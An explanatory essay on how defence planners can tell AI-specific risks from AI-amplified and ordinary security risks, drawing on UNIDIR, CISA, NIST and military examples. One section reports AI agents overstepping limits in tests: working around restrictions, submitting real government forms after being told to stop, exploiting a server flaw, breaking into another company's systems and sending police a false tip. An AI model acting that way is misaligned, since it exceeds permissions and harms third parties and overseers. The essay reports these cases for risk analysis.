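# Separating AI-specific risks from other security risks in defence strategy

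## What counts as an AI-specific risk in defence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in drone footage, summarise intercepted radio traffic, schedule aircraft repairs and, in some weapons, select targets. Defence ministries that write AI strategies list the dangers of using the technology. An AI-specific risk is a danger that comes from how an AI system works, and that would disappear or change in kind if ordinary software or a person did the same task. Most lists also include many dangers that do not fit this definition.

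A defence planner with a list of twenty "AI" dangers must identify which ones AI causes, because that determines who is responsible for each danger, how to test for it and what to spend on it. The list might include a target recogniser that mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, a forged video of a general surrendering, and the theft of laptops from a contractor. Laptop theft calls for locks and disk encryption, with or without AI. The recogniser needs test images from the terrain where the army will use it, and someone whose job is to collect them.

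### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

Planners often use these four words interchangeably. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as any actual or possible condition that might cause an accident resulting in death, injury, illness or damage, according to *System Safety*, an article in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers. A tanker drone whose steering software can misjudge the gap to the aircraft it is refuelling is a hazard, even if nobody intends harm.

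Definitions of the other three terms come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office audit of how federal agencies had assessed AI risks to critical infrastructure. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its people or the nation. This includes storms, but defence staff mostly mean an enemy, such as a jamming unit within range of a drone's radio link. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat can exploit, such as a drone's inability to return home once the link drops. Risk combines how likely the event is with how bad it would be, for example a one-in-fifty chance that jamming brings down a sortie and leaves a convoy without cover for an hour.

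Risk assessments tend to leave out likelihood. GAO examined 17 AI risk assessments, covering 16 sectors (including the defence industrial base) and one subsector. Only one gave the likelihood of the dangers it listed, and none combined likelihood with impact into a level of risk. The agencies had 90 days to do the work, and the official template did not ask for likelihood. *Risk Assessments Methodologies and Opportunities* (Du Mont, 2020) reports that there is no broadly accepted method for assessing risks to national security strategy, whereas intelligence analysts have long had consistent frameworks for assessing threats and regular training in them. If the planner's list of twenty entries records neither the likelihood nor the size of each risk, nobody can use it to check whether AI makes a risk more likely or larger.

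### What "AI" means in a defence ministry

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence AI Strategy* (2022) describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. The ministry's later directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, "especially" when they learn from data how to do them. Its diagram of techniques includes both expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote, and large language models. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, uses a narrower definition under which an AI system learns from data and improves its own behaviour. A rule-based system can therefore count as AI under the directive but not under the survey's definition.

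Rule-based automation follows rules written by its engineers. Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, much of it built at first on complex decision trees, and for decades they have also had missiles that select a radar to hit without further human input. Under the UK directive, a system is "automated" if it performs only pre-programmed actions, and "autonomous" if it takes a high-level goal and chooses among courses of action. When a rule-based system goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the rule responsible. Rule-based automation is the "ordinary software" in the definition of an AI-specific risk, so other systems are compared against it.

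A trained classifier has learned from examples to sort its inputs into categories, such as tanks and lorries, or friends and strangers. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm, trained on more than 800,000 image frames, that can lock on to fixed targets without its operator. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 well-chosen stills can show far more variety than nine hours of continuous film. But it is right to ask what the images left out, because a classifier is least reliable where the battlefield differs from its training data.

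Language models produce text by predicting likely next words. The US Department of Defense's GAMECHANGER uses one mainly to search the department's policy documents, and Wood and colleagues consider it fairly safe because it retrieves text more than it writes it. They are more critical of iFinder, which the German armed forces use and which can also generate text. Its maker says it cannot fabricate answers, a claim they think is almost certainly false. Their most concrete worry is that a model paraphrasing a rule may replace a term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning, changing what the rule permits.

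Agents pursue a goal through a series of actions that they choose themselves. Some are office software, such as the agents on Ask Sage, a platform for US government staff, which carry out tasks at a user's request. Others can fly aircraft. In a trial by the German firm Helsing, its Centaur system flew a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a human on board to supervise, against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Centaur had learned by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in simulation on a scale no pilot could match. Systems trained this way can find tactics that people would miss, so people may be unable to predict or explain what the systems do.

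Even within one of these groups the risks differ, so listing "bias" for every system would not show a tester what to test. Clearview AI offered Ukraine a face-recognition system, where the obvious risk is more false matches for some ethnic groups. Primer sells a system that monitors Russian radio traffic, and it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Software that predicts when aircraft need repair learns mostly from aircraft that returned, because the worst failures often destroy both the aircraft and its data.

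Wood and colleagues conclude that people should avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible. That is probably too strict for a strategy, since a document covering hundreds of systems needs some headings, and the survey itself acknowledges that certain problems affect several techniques. The sensible part of the advice is to write each entry about a named type of system doing a named task. The UK directive already partly takes this approach. It applies to a language model in a human-resources application, but not to common office assistants where the result matters little.

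### Three classes of risk

With the system and the task named, each danger can go into one of three classes.

*AI-specific* risks come from how the AI system works. Puscas's *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle on silent watch. Its navigation system detects trees close to a warehouse and learns to associate the two, although they are unrelated. It may then predict a warehouse wherever it detects trees. A soldier on the same watch can also get lost, but neither a soldier nor software that follows a surveyed map can get lost in this way.

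An *AI-amplified* risk is one that existed before AI but becomes more likely, larger or faster when someone uses it. For example, spies have long written deceptive letters to people with access to secrets, and a language model lets them write to everyone on a naval base in an afternoon.

A *non-AI* risk would be the same size if no AI were in use. For example, a port with a single fuel pier is vulnerable to a storm or missile strike that closes the pier, whether or not the port uses AI.

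AI-amplified risks can also include existing risks that AI reduces. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator, which reduces the risk that jamming will make the attack fail. The same module creates a new risk, because it may pick the wrong target when no operator can correct it, so one device needs two entries. Measuring how much AI changes a risk requires a baseline, which is the same task done without AI. The difference from that baseline is the marginal risk.

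An adversary's use of AI usually belongs in the AI-amplified class. Faster phishing, cheaper forged video and better-aimed cyber attacks are stronger versions of familiar threats, and the staff who already defend against those threats should continue to do so. Two cases are AI-specific instead. The first is an adversary corrupting the data from which a friendly system learns. This danger exists only because the system learns from data, whether or not the attacker used AI. The second is a failure of the adversary's own AI, such as an early-warning tool that misreads an exercise as preparation for an attack. The planner can neither test nor repair that tool, so the remaining option is diplomacy, which UNIDIR had in mind when it classified AI risks.

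### UNIDIR's taxonomy and its main rival

Puscas's *AI and International Security*, the full study UNIDIR published in October 2023, divides AI risks into two groups. Risks of the technology include safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and problems in how people and machines interact. Risks to global security include miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons. The study was meant to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures, the agreements by which states reduce mistrust and misunderstanding, so it covers a wide range of risks and does not rank them. Puscas acknowledges that the boundaries are loose and mentions other ways to classify the risks. In 2020 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks. In 2023 two British institutes sorted risks by the stage of a system's life at which they arise.

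The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a simpler classification in December 2023, which GAO reproduces: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. CISA groups risks by the role AI plays in an event, while UNIDIR separates weaknesses in AI systems from consequences in the world. Neither scheme separates risks by whether they existed before AI, so both match the three classes only approximately.

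| UNIDIR category | Nearest CISA category | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Failures in design and implementation | AI-specific |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks targeting AI systems | AI-specific if the attack exploits how the model learns or decides; otherwise often non-AI |
| Human–machine interaction | Failures in design and implementation, in part | Often AI-amplified |
| Miscalculation | None | AI-amplified |
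| Escalation | None | Mostly AI-amplified |
| Proliferation | Attacks using AI, in part | Mostly AI-amplified |

The third row, human–machine interaction, is hard to classify. UNIDIR counts it among the risks of AI technology, yet Puscas notes that researchers have studied such problems for more than five decades. The shorter brief uses the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which was involved in strikes on friendly forces in the early 2000s. Its operators trusted it too much and its interfaces were poor, but the system did not technically fail. Patriot ran on conventional automation at that time, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, predates the systems now under discussion. A planner who labels UNIDIR's whole first cluster "AI-specific" will therefore include some older problems.

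CISA's division has a different gap. None of its three categories fits well when an intelligence tool works as designed and nobody attacks it, but a government reads too much into its forecast and mobilises. That case hardly matters to a power company, but a defence ministry can't leave it out. UNIDIR's second cluster covers it, but may count the same risk twice. For example, a brittle early-warning system can appear as both a safety failure and a path to escalation, even though the failure and the escalation are cause and effect within a single danger.

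### What the risk section of a strategy decides

A defence strategy is a government's statement of what its armed forces are for, which dangers they must prepare for, and where money and people will go. Civilian officials and military staff usually draft it together, under ministers. For AI in Britain, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets the policy framework, the Defence AI Centre leads on research and technical questions, and the two jointly keep the strategy coherent. American commanders, working under civilian policy direction, use the common Joint Risk Analysis Methodology to assess risk. According to an article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, such judgements give one threat, region, service or capability priority over another, and urgent operations priority over later needs.

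Calling something an AI risk affects how it is handled later. The UK directive leaves general risk management to the ministry's existing rules, but projects must also run a hazard analysis (a structured search for ways the system could cause harm) to find the hazards that AI introduces. They must report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. Where an AI component carries a major risk or worse, the project should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. These requirements depend on someone being able to tell which hazards AI introduced. If a project mistakenly labels an old danger as an AI risk, scarce AI testers spend their time on a problem that security staff already handle. Mistaking an AI risk for an ordinary one is probably worse, because testers will then look for a bug in the code when the fault is in the training data.

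There are four views on where to draw the line between AI-specific risks and other security risks, or whether to draw it at all. One is that AI systems fail in distinctive ways and so need their own tests and owners. Another is that AI mostly makes existing dangers larger or smaller, and that planners should count only the difference. A third, from safety engineering, is that accidents arise from people, procedures and machines acting together, so there is no separate AI share to measure. Finally, some strategists think planners leave out the most important risk, which is adopting AI more slowly than an adversary does.

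## The view that AI fails in ways of its own

The case for giving AI its own entries in a defence strategy starts from how engineers show that ordinary software is safe. They write down what the program must do, build it in parts that trace back to those requirements, and test each part. When a test fails, they find the faulty lines, correct them and test again. None of these steps works properly on a system that learned its behaviour from data, so a ministry that relies on them can approve a system that will fail in the field.

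*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes in detail where standard methods stop working. The study covers nuclear sites, not weapons, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to share the weaknesses of any other AI.

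### Requirements and learned behaviour

Suppose an army orders software to identify tanks in drone video. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture, and Adelard points out that anyone who could would probably not need AI. Instead, the developers collect pictures, label them, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels, so the labelled pictures serve as the specification. If nearly all of them come from exercises, where crews park in the open, the model can match every label and still miss a tank under netting, even though the written requirement covers hidden tanks too.

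With ordinary software, a reviewer could trace the requirement through the design to the code and notice the gap. No identifiable part of a trained model corresponds to the word "tank", so the reviewer has nothing to trace. Engineers can still check that the code running the model does not crash, but to test the model itself they can do little more than feed in examples and look at the outputs.

That kind of testing is good enough for a speed limiter, because its behaviour between test points is predictable. If it works at 49, 50 and 51 kilometres an hour, it will work at 30. A learned model may give different answers to two pictures that look the same to a person, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. There are also too many possible pictures to test them all. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number has more than 24,000 digits. Adelard concludes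 that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that nuclear regulators expect.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions where it is used. It is most obvious when an army moves to new terrain. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They write that such risks are already visible in deployed systems. However, the two works they cite for this example are a study of how drivers understand automated cars and a general theory of AI errors, so it is safer to read the example as an illustration than as a battlefield report.

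A model can also do badly on terrain that was in its training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon trained on many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to improve the European results, they may make it worse in the tropics without noticing, because they don't test it there.

Ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually test on pictures set aside from the same collection they used for training. If that collection has no deserts, neither does the test, and even an accurate score of 98% doesn't show how well the model works in a desert. Conventional software has limits too, but engineers can generally state them. For example, a ballistic calculator valid up to 3,000 metres can reject an input of 4,000. It is much harder to write a rule that rejects scenes unlike the training pictures. Developers can add a second model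 that flags unusual inputs, but someone has to test that model too.

### Misplaced confidence

Many classifiers report a percentage with each answer. Setting a weapon to hold fire below, say, 95% can fail as a safeguard, because the figure can be high even when the object fits none of the classifier's categories. Suppose the categories are tank, lorry and car, and the camera points at a combine harvester. The model computes a raw score for each category, perhaps 8, 4 and 3. A standard formula then raises the number e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by the total. For "tank" this gives 2,981 out of 3,056, or 98%, which is above the threshold.

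The formula compares the three categories only with one another. A result of 98% means that the harvester looks far more like a tank than like a lorry or a car, which may well be true. An operator will probably misread it as meaning that 98 out of 100 such objects are tanks.

An acceptance test that only counts right and wrong answers will not reveal this. Testers would have to collect all the answers given with about 95% confidence and check whether about 95% of them were right. Even a good result holds only for conditions like those of the test. The army most needs this safeguard under distribution shift, but that is also when it is weakest, because the percentages can become wrong along with the answers.

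### Fabricated answers

A related fault of language models is that they can produce fluent but false text. Adelard does not expect developers to eliminate such fabrications in general, and advises them to design the surrounding system to catch any that occur.

If a staff officer asks how much weight a bridge on a convoy route can bear and the army's records contain no figure, a database will return a blank, but a language model may return "60 tonnes" in the same format as the true figures for the other bridges. Software tests that check whether an answer arrives on time and in the right units will pass it, and a programmer who looks for a faulty line of code will not find one.

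Testers should ask the tool questions whose answers they already know. But the officer uses it for questions the officer can't answer, and those are more likely to concern poorly documented places. Linking each answer to a source document helps if someone opens the document. Automation bias is an older problem, but fabricated answers are a new kind of error for people to trust.

### Opacity

When a neural network picks the wrong target, investigators cannot look up the rule responsible, as they could with rule-based software. The network computes its output from at least millions of numbers, none of which means much on its own. Replaying the input can reproduce the error without showing which other inputs would cause it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a weapon selects a lethal target because of faulty sensors, too fast for its operator to override. With a conventional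 weapon, engineers could trace the bad reading through to the decision, but Adelard considers such tracing infeasible for complex models.

No measurement comparable to those used in arms control shows in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts on both sides could check the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks in terms people can understand, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

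Opacity does harm only indirectly, by making the other failures harder to find and fix. It also makes estimates of their likelihood less certain, so in a risk register it probably belongs in the ratings of those failures, as a reason for wider margins. Simmons-Edler and colleagues lean towards a similar view when they prioritise real-world performance over interpretability in setting standards.

### Change after deployment

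A model can become less accurate without being changed, because conditions in the world come to differ from its training data. If an enemy starts welding metal cages onto its tanks, a model trained to recognise bare tanks may begin to miss the modified ones. The army's acceptance test would not reveal the problem if it used only bare tanks. Conventional software can also go out of date, but its engineers can often identify which assumption no longer holds.

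Retraining the model to fix this failure can introduce new errors. Adelard stresses that retraining affects behaviour on all inputs, including those the model used to handle correctly. If the developers add 5,000 pictures of caged tanks and retrain the model, the new version may find the caged tanks but also start to flag farm trailers with metal frames. In conventional software, engineers test the new function and run a set of checks on the old ones. After retraining a model, they have to repeat all the tests, which is slow and expensive if the enemy changes its vehicles every few weeks.

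Some systems keep learning while in use. Adelard argues that to approve such a system, assessors would have to show that every change it could undergo is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The study therefore mostly assumes that developers freeze the model before deployment. A ministry can remove this part of the risk by requiring the same, but its systems will then adapt more slowly.

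### The same error in every copy

An army may load one model into hundreds of drones. If 100 sentries each miss a camouflaged vehicle 5% of the time, independently of one another, five will miss it on average, and the chance that 20 or more miss the same vehicle is below one in a million. A hundred drones whose shared model fails on 5% of scenes also average five misses, but if they all see the same view, all 100 miss the vehicle together one time in twenty. A bench test of one drone measures only its 95% success rate, so it cannot show that the drones would fail together.

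Real sentries' mistakes are not fully independent, since sentries attend the same schools, and real drones don't always make the same mistakes, since they see a scene from different angles. Drones are still more likely than sentries to make the same mistake, and the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on a second drone to check the first.

Repeated error is the weakest of the mechanisms as an argument for new entries, because ordinary software has it too. A bug in a missile's guidance code is in every missile of that type, so the repetition is new only in comparison with people. AI adds to the problem when different contractors build on the same pre-trained model, since an army that buys from two suppliers may get the same errors from both. Shared code libraries have long caused similar trouble, so it is safest to class this risk as AI-amplified.

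### NIST's list of differences

*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023, covers much of the same material. An appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software lists 14 risks. The table groups them by subject, and its last column sorts them into the classes defined earlier.

| Subject | Risks on NIST's list | Class |
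|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data may not represent the intended use, may carry bias, and may lack a known right answer; the system depends on large and complex data; data may go stale or lose its original context | AI-specific |
| Model | Changes during training may fundamentally alter performance; pre-trained models can add uncertainty and bias and make results harder to reproduce; their failures are harder to predict; systems may contain billions or trillions of decision points | AI-specific, except sheer scale |
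| Testing | Opacity and poor reproducibility; immature standards for testing and documentation; difficulty in deciding what to test; side effects that only statistical measures can reveal | Mostly AI-specific |
| Upkeep | More frequent maintenance because data or models drift | AI-specific |
| Wider costs | Loss of privacy as systems combine more data; computing costs and their effect on the environment | AI-amplified |

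NIST describes the 14 risks as "new or increased", so it never set out to separate AI-specific risks from AI-amplified ones, and the last row shows the result. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST gives privacy and the energy demands of computing as examples of risks that AI shares with other software. A planner who copies the appendix into a strategy under the heading "unique to AI" will mislabel both.

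For general software risks, NIST points organisations to existing guidance, including its own frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and secure software development. Its examples of shared risks include those to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data, and to the security of the underlying software and hardware. It also advises against treating AI risks in isolation from an organisation's other risks. So NIST, which published the best-known list of differences, does not want a separate AI department to be responsible for everything on an AI system. Existing security teams would still handle problems such as unencrypted disks.

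NIST also names gaps in the older guidance, including harmful bias, generative AI, attacks on machine learning (such as poisoned training data), and "off-label" use, in which someone adapts a model trained for one field to another. Off-label use is an obvious danger in defence, where a unit under pressure may use a tool for spotting damaged vehicles to find targets. The list predates most current military agents. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In April 2026 it also released a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

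### Where the rules for weapons draw the line

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group from Harvard and the US Army War College, want the law to distinguish autonomous weapons that use modern AI from those that don't. They say existing rules treat both as one category. The definition the United States gave the United Nations covers any system that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. Critics say this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most weapons that armies have or will soon have.

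The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies to all autonomous weapons, including those with AI. It calls for a review after updates to a model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it does not define which updates are "substantial" enough to require new testing. Developers could reasonably argue either way about the caged-tank retraining described above. The objection applies less to British rules, since the UK directive already instructs projects to look for the hazards that AI introduces.

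To draw the line, they propose two criteria, and a system must meet both to trigger extra oversight:

1. The system uses AI methods, such as neural networks, that are necessary for it to function and that pose AI-specific risks. Examples of these risks are misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment, and degrading in unfamiliar environments because the model generalises poorly beyond its training data.
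2. The system takes part in semi-autonomous or fully autonomous targeting and use of force. At least one capability that requires AI must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, and with or without human oversight.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the Israeli Harpy, deployed in the late 1980s, as their example of an older autonomous weapon. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects a target's radar signal and then crashes into the target. They regard it as predictable, with simple tracking functions that earlier rules already cover. Engineers chose the signals that trigger an attack, and on a test range they can vary a transmitter's frequency until the Harpy stops responding. They cannot test a system that recognises tanks by appearance in the same way, because no single measurement defines what a tank looks like.

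The contrast is right about the mechanism, but a Harpy attack can still be unpredictable because the crew that launches the weapon may not know which radars will be on when it arrives. An air-traffic radar with a similar signal could be at risk, which is a serious danger that existed before learned targeting.

Russia's Lancet, which armed forces have used widely in Ukraine, is also a loitering munition. It reportedly carries AI that can identify targets, and in that mode it easily meets the second criterion. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because an operator can also steer a Lancet by video, so AI is not "necessary" to the weapon as a whole. But AI is necessary to the automatic targeting, and the second criterion is about a capability that requires AI, so the Lancet meets both criteria if they are applied to each capability separately.

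The basic version of the Geran-2, a Russian long-range attack drone, does not meet the criteria set by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. This version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, and no learned component chooses what to hit. Their table of systems that meet the criteria nevertheless includes the Geran-2. A version with learned image recognition would meet them. The criteria therefore have to be applied to a particular version of a weapon, with particular software.

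A deeper problem with the first criterion is that it is meant to identify weapons with AI-specific risks, but one of its conditions is that the weapon poses such risks. Officials cannot apply it unless they can already tell which risks are AI-specific. Simmons-Edler and colleagues go on to state that systems meeting the criteria exhibit unique risks, which is therefore partly true by definition.

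Their examples only partly solve this problem. Misidentifying a target is not specific to AI, since a Harpy can attack the wrong radar and a soldier can shoot at the wrong vehicle. People can also escalate unpredictably. Poor generalisation from training data is different because a system without training data cannot suffer from it, and much of the drift after deployment has the same source.

Splitting the criterion into two steps can repair it. An official would first ask whether the weapon needs a learned component to choose or attack targets, which can be answered from the developer's design documents without any theory of risk. Testers would then measure how far performance drops in a new climate, after an update, or with a damaged sensor. A learned weapon whose performance dropped little would still fall under the special rules, but its register would show a lower rating. This version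 also fits the measures Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend, including stress tests in changed conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment.

Their second criterion limits the rules to the use of force, which makes sense for weapons law but is too narrow for a defence strategy. It excludes software that predicts aircraft repairs, even though a model trained mostly on aircraft that returned from their missions has an AI-specific weakness that can kill a crew. A strategy should apply the revised first criterion to any function that matters to safety or to the mission.

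### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent can turn an error into an action on someone else's system. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, published a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Some of the actions involved websites belonging to federal, state and local government bodies in the United States.

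The cases differ in ways that matter for a risk register. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool and used a flaw in the server to finish the calculation.

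In the best-known case, the model broke no written rule. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to the report as quoted by The Pulse of NH. A human clerk with the same instructions probably would not have needed a rule against inventing a witness. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was writing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

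Agents therefore make the gap between written requirements and learned behaviour more dangerous. An agent given a list of forbidden actions may try anything that is not on the list, and sometimes things that are. A conventional script can also do damage, but when it cannot load a page, it reports an error and stops rather than looking for another way to reach it.

The same could happen at a supply depot. A planner asks an agent to rehearse an order for spare engines in a training copy of the ordering system. The copy is offline, so the agent places the order in the real system. The agent's account has permission to place orders, so access controls don't flag the order. A rehearsal with a working copy would not have revealed the problem either. To find it, testers have to deliberately remove files, cut connections and refuse permissions, then see whether the agent stops.

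The cases do not show how often this happens. Anthropic judged that they had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and told the police nine days later. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. A ministry that runs agents needs logs that would show an unwanted order within hours and someone to read them.

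Older safeguards also matter here. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, a mistake any security team would recognise. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A defence risk register would need two entries for such an event. Network staff would be responsible for the open connection, which is a non-AI risk, and AI testers would be responsible for the model's behaviour once it reached the internet.

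## The view that AI mostly changes the size of existing risks

People who take this view can accept that AI fails in its own ways and still doubt that this should decide what goes into a strategy. Armies misidentified vehicles, trusted bad intelligence and left networks unsecured long before they used AI. The planner's question is then how many of these events AI causes or prevents, and how much harm each one does. A weight limit fabricated by an AI and one mistyped by a clerk can send the same convoy onto the same weak bridge, so both belong in one count of errors.

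In an early version of this argument, reported in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues urged NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of other technology. Anyone who wanted to treat an AI risk separately would then have to show where existing guidance falls short. Grotto accepts that this is sometimes possible. Security teams normally patch flaws, but when slightly distorted data fools a face-recognition model, the weakness may lie in how the model learned. Biased decisions, by contrast, were a problem in credit scoring long before lenders used AI.

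The presumption suits a ministry with few AI testers because it leaves most entries with teams that already have budgets and procedures. It also makes decisions about AI tools fairer. If a tool gets one report in 250 wrong and the analysts it assists get one in 200 wrong, its mistakes alone are a poor reason to reject it.

### What official assessments have found

British assessments support this view well for threats from adversaries using AI. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials judged generative AI more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though they expected it to sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They also thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. They did not consider military uses, so the document provides no evidence about weapons.

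Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC expected attackers to use AI mostly to improve techniques they already had, such as searching for software flaws and writing deceptive emails. It also warned that the AI systems organisations install would give attackers more targets. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. That forecast looks doubtful because an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026.

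The main forecast has proved more accurate. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote-access service. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* notes that some attackers used AI, but the NCSC observed no case in which it gave them a new kind of attack. The attackers are familiar too. In June 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, linked states to about 75% of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered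 cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

These figures all count attacks, so they are poor evidence of how often a ministry's own AI fails. They would not include a recogniser that misses a tank with a cage welded to it, for example, because nobody attacked the recogniser.

The nearest military equivalent is Kunertova's (2026) argument in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but increases the damage they can cause. Once commanders depend on an AI tool, an enemy who corrupts its data may leave them unable to see what is happening or make decisions under pressure. Kunertova also expects AI to leave more room for human error and miscalculation. The study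 draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not a count of failures, so its conclusions are informed opinion.

An August 2026 statement from the NCSC fits this view less well. After AI models under evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. He also told organisations to keep following established security practice. The NCSC has seen no new class of attack, but it is evidently worried about what AI systems do by themselves.

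### A six-step procedure, and what a ministry must change

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this view into a procedure for assessing the risks of open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Critics had warned that such models could help people run scams or make bioweapons. To clarify the dispute, Kapoor and colleagues asked how much the models added to the risk that already existed, for instance from web search.

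The six steps can be applied to an enemy's use of AI with little change, but they need more adapting for a ministry's own AI systems, such as a tool that summarises intercepted radio messages.

| Step | For an open model | For a ministry's own summarising tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | What could go wrong without an enemy, such as a summary that omits a warning |
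| 2. Describe the existing risk | How common the misuse is without open models | How many such errors analysts make now |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Spam filters, laws | Second readers, other intelligence sources |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds, given those defences | Missed errors with the tool minus missed errors without it |
| 5. Judge how easily new defences could help | Whether people can adapt, for example with better detection software | Whether the unit can add reviewers, or limit or withdraw the tool |
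| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | How models, attackers and defences may change | Whether the test messages resemble those of the next conflict |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

They also tried the procedure on two dangers. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers already had free tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a model adjusted to depict one person let people without any skill produce them, and the defences were weak. Both dangers existed before AI, so the different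 results show that the procedure can distinguish a large increase in an existing risk from a small one.

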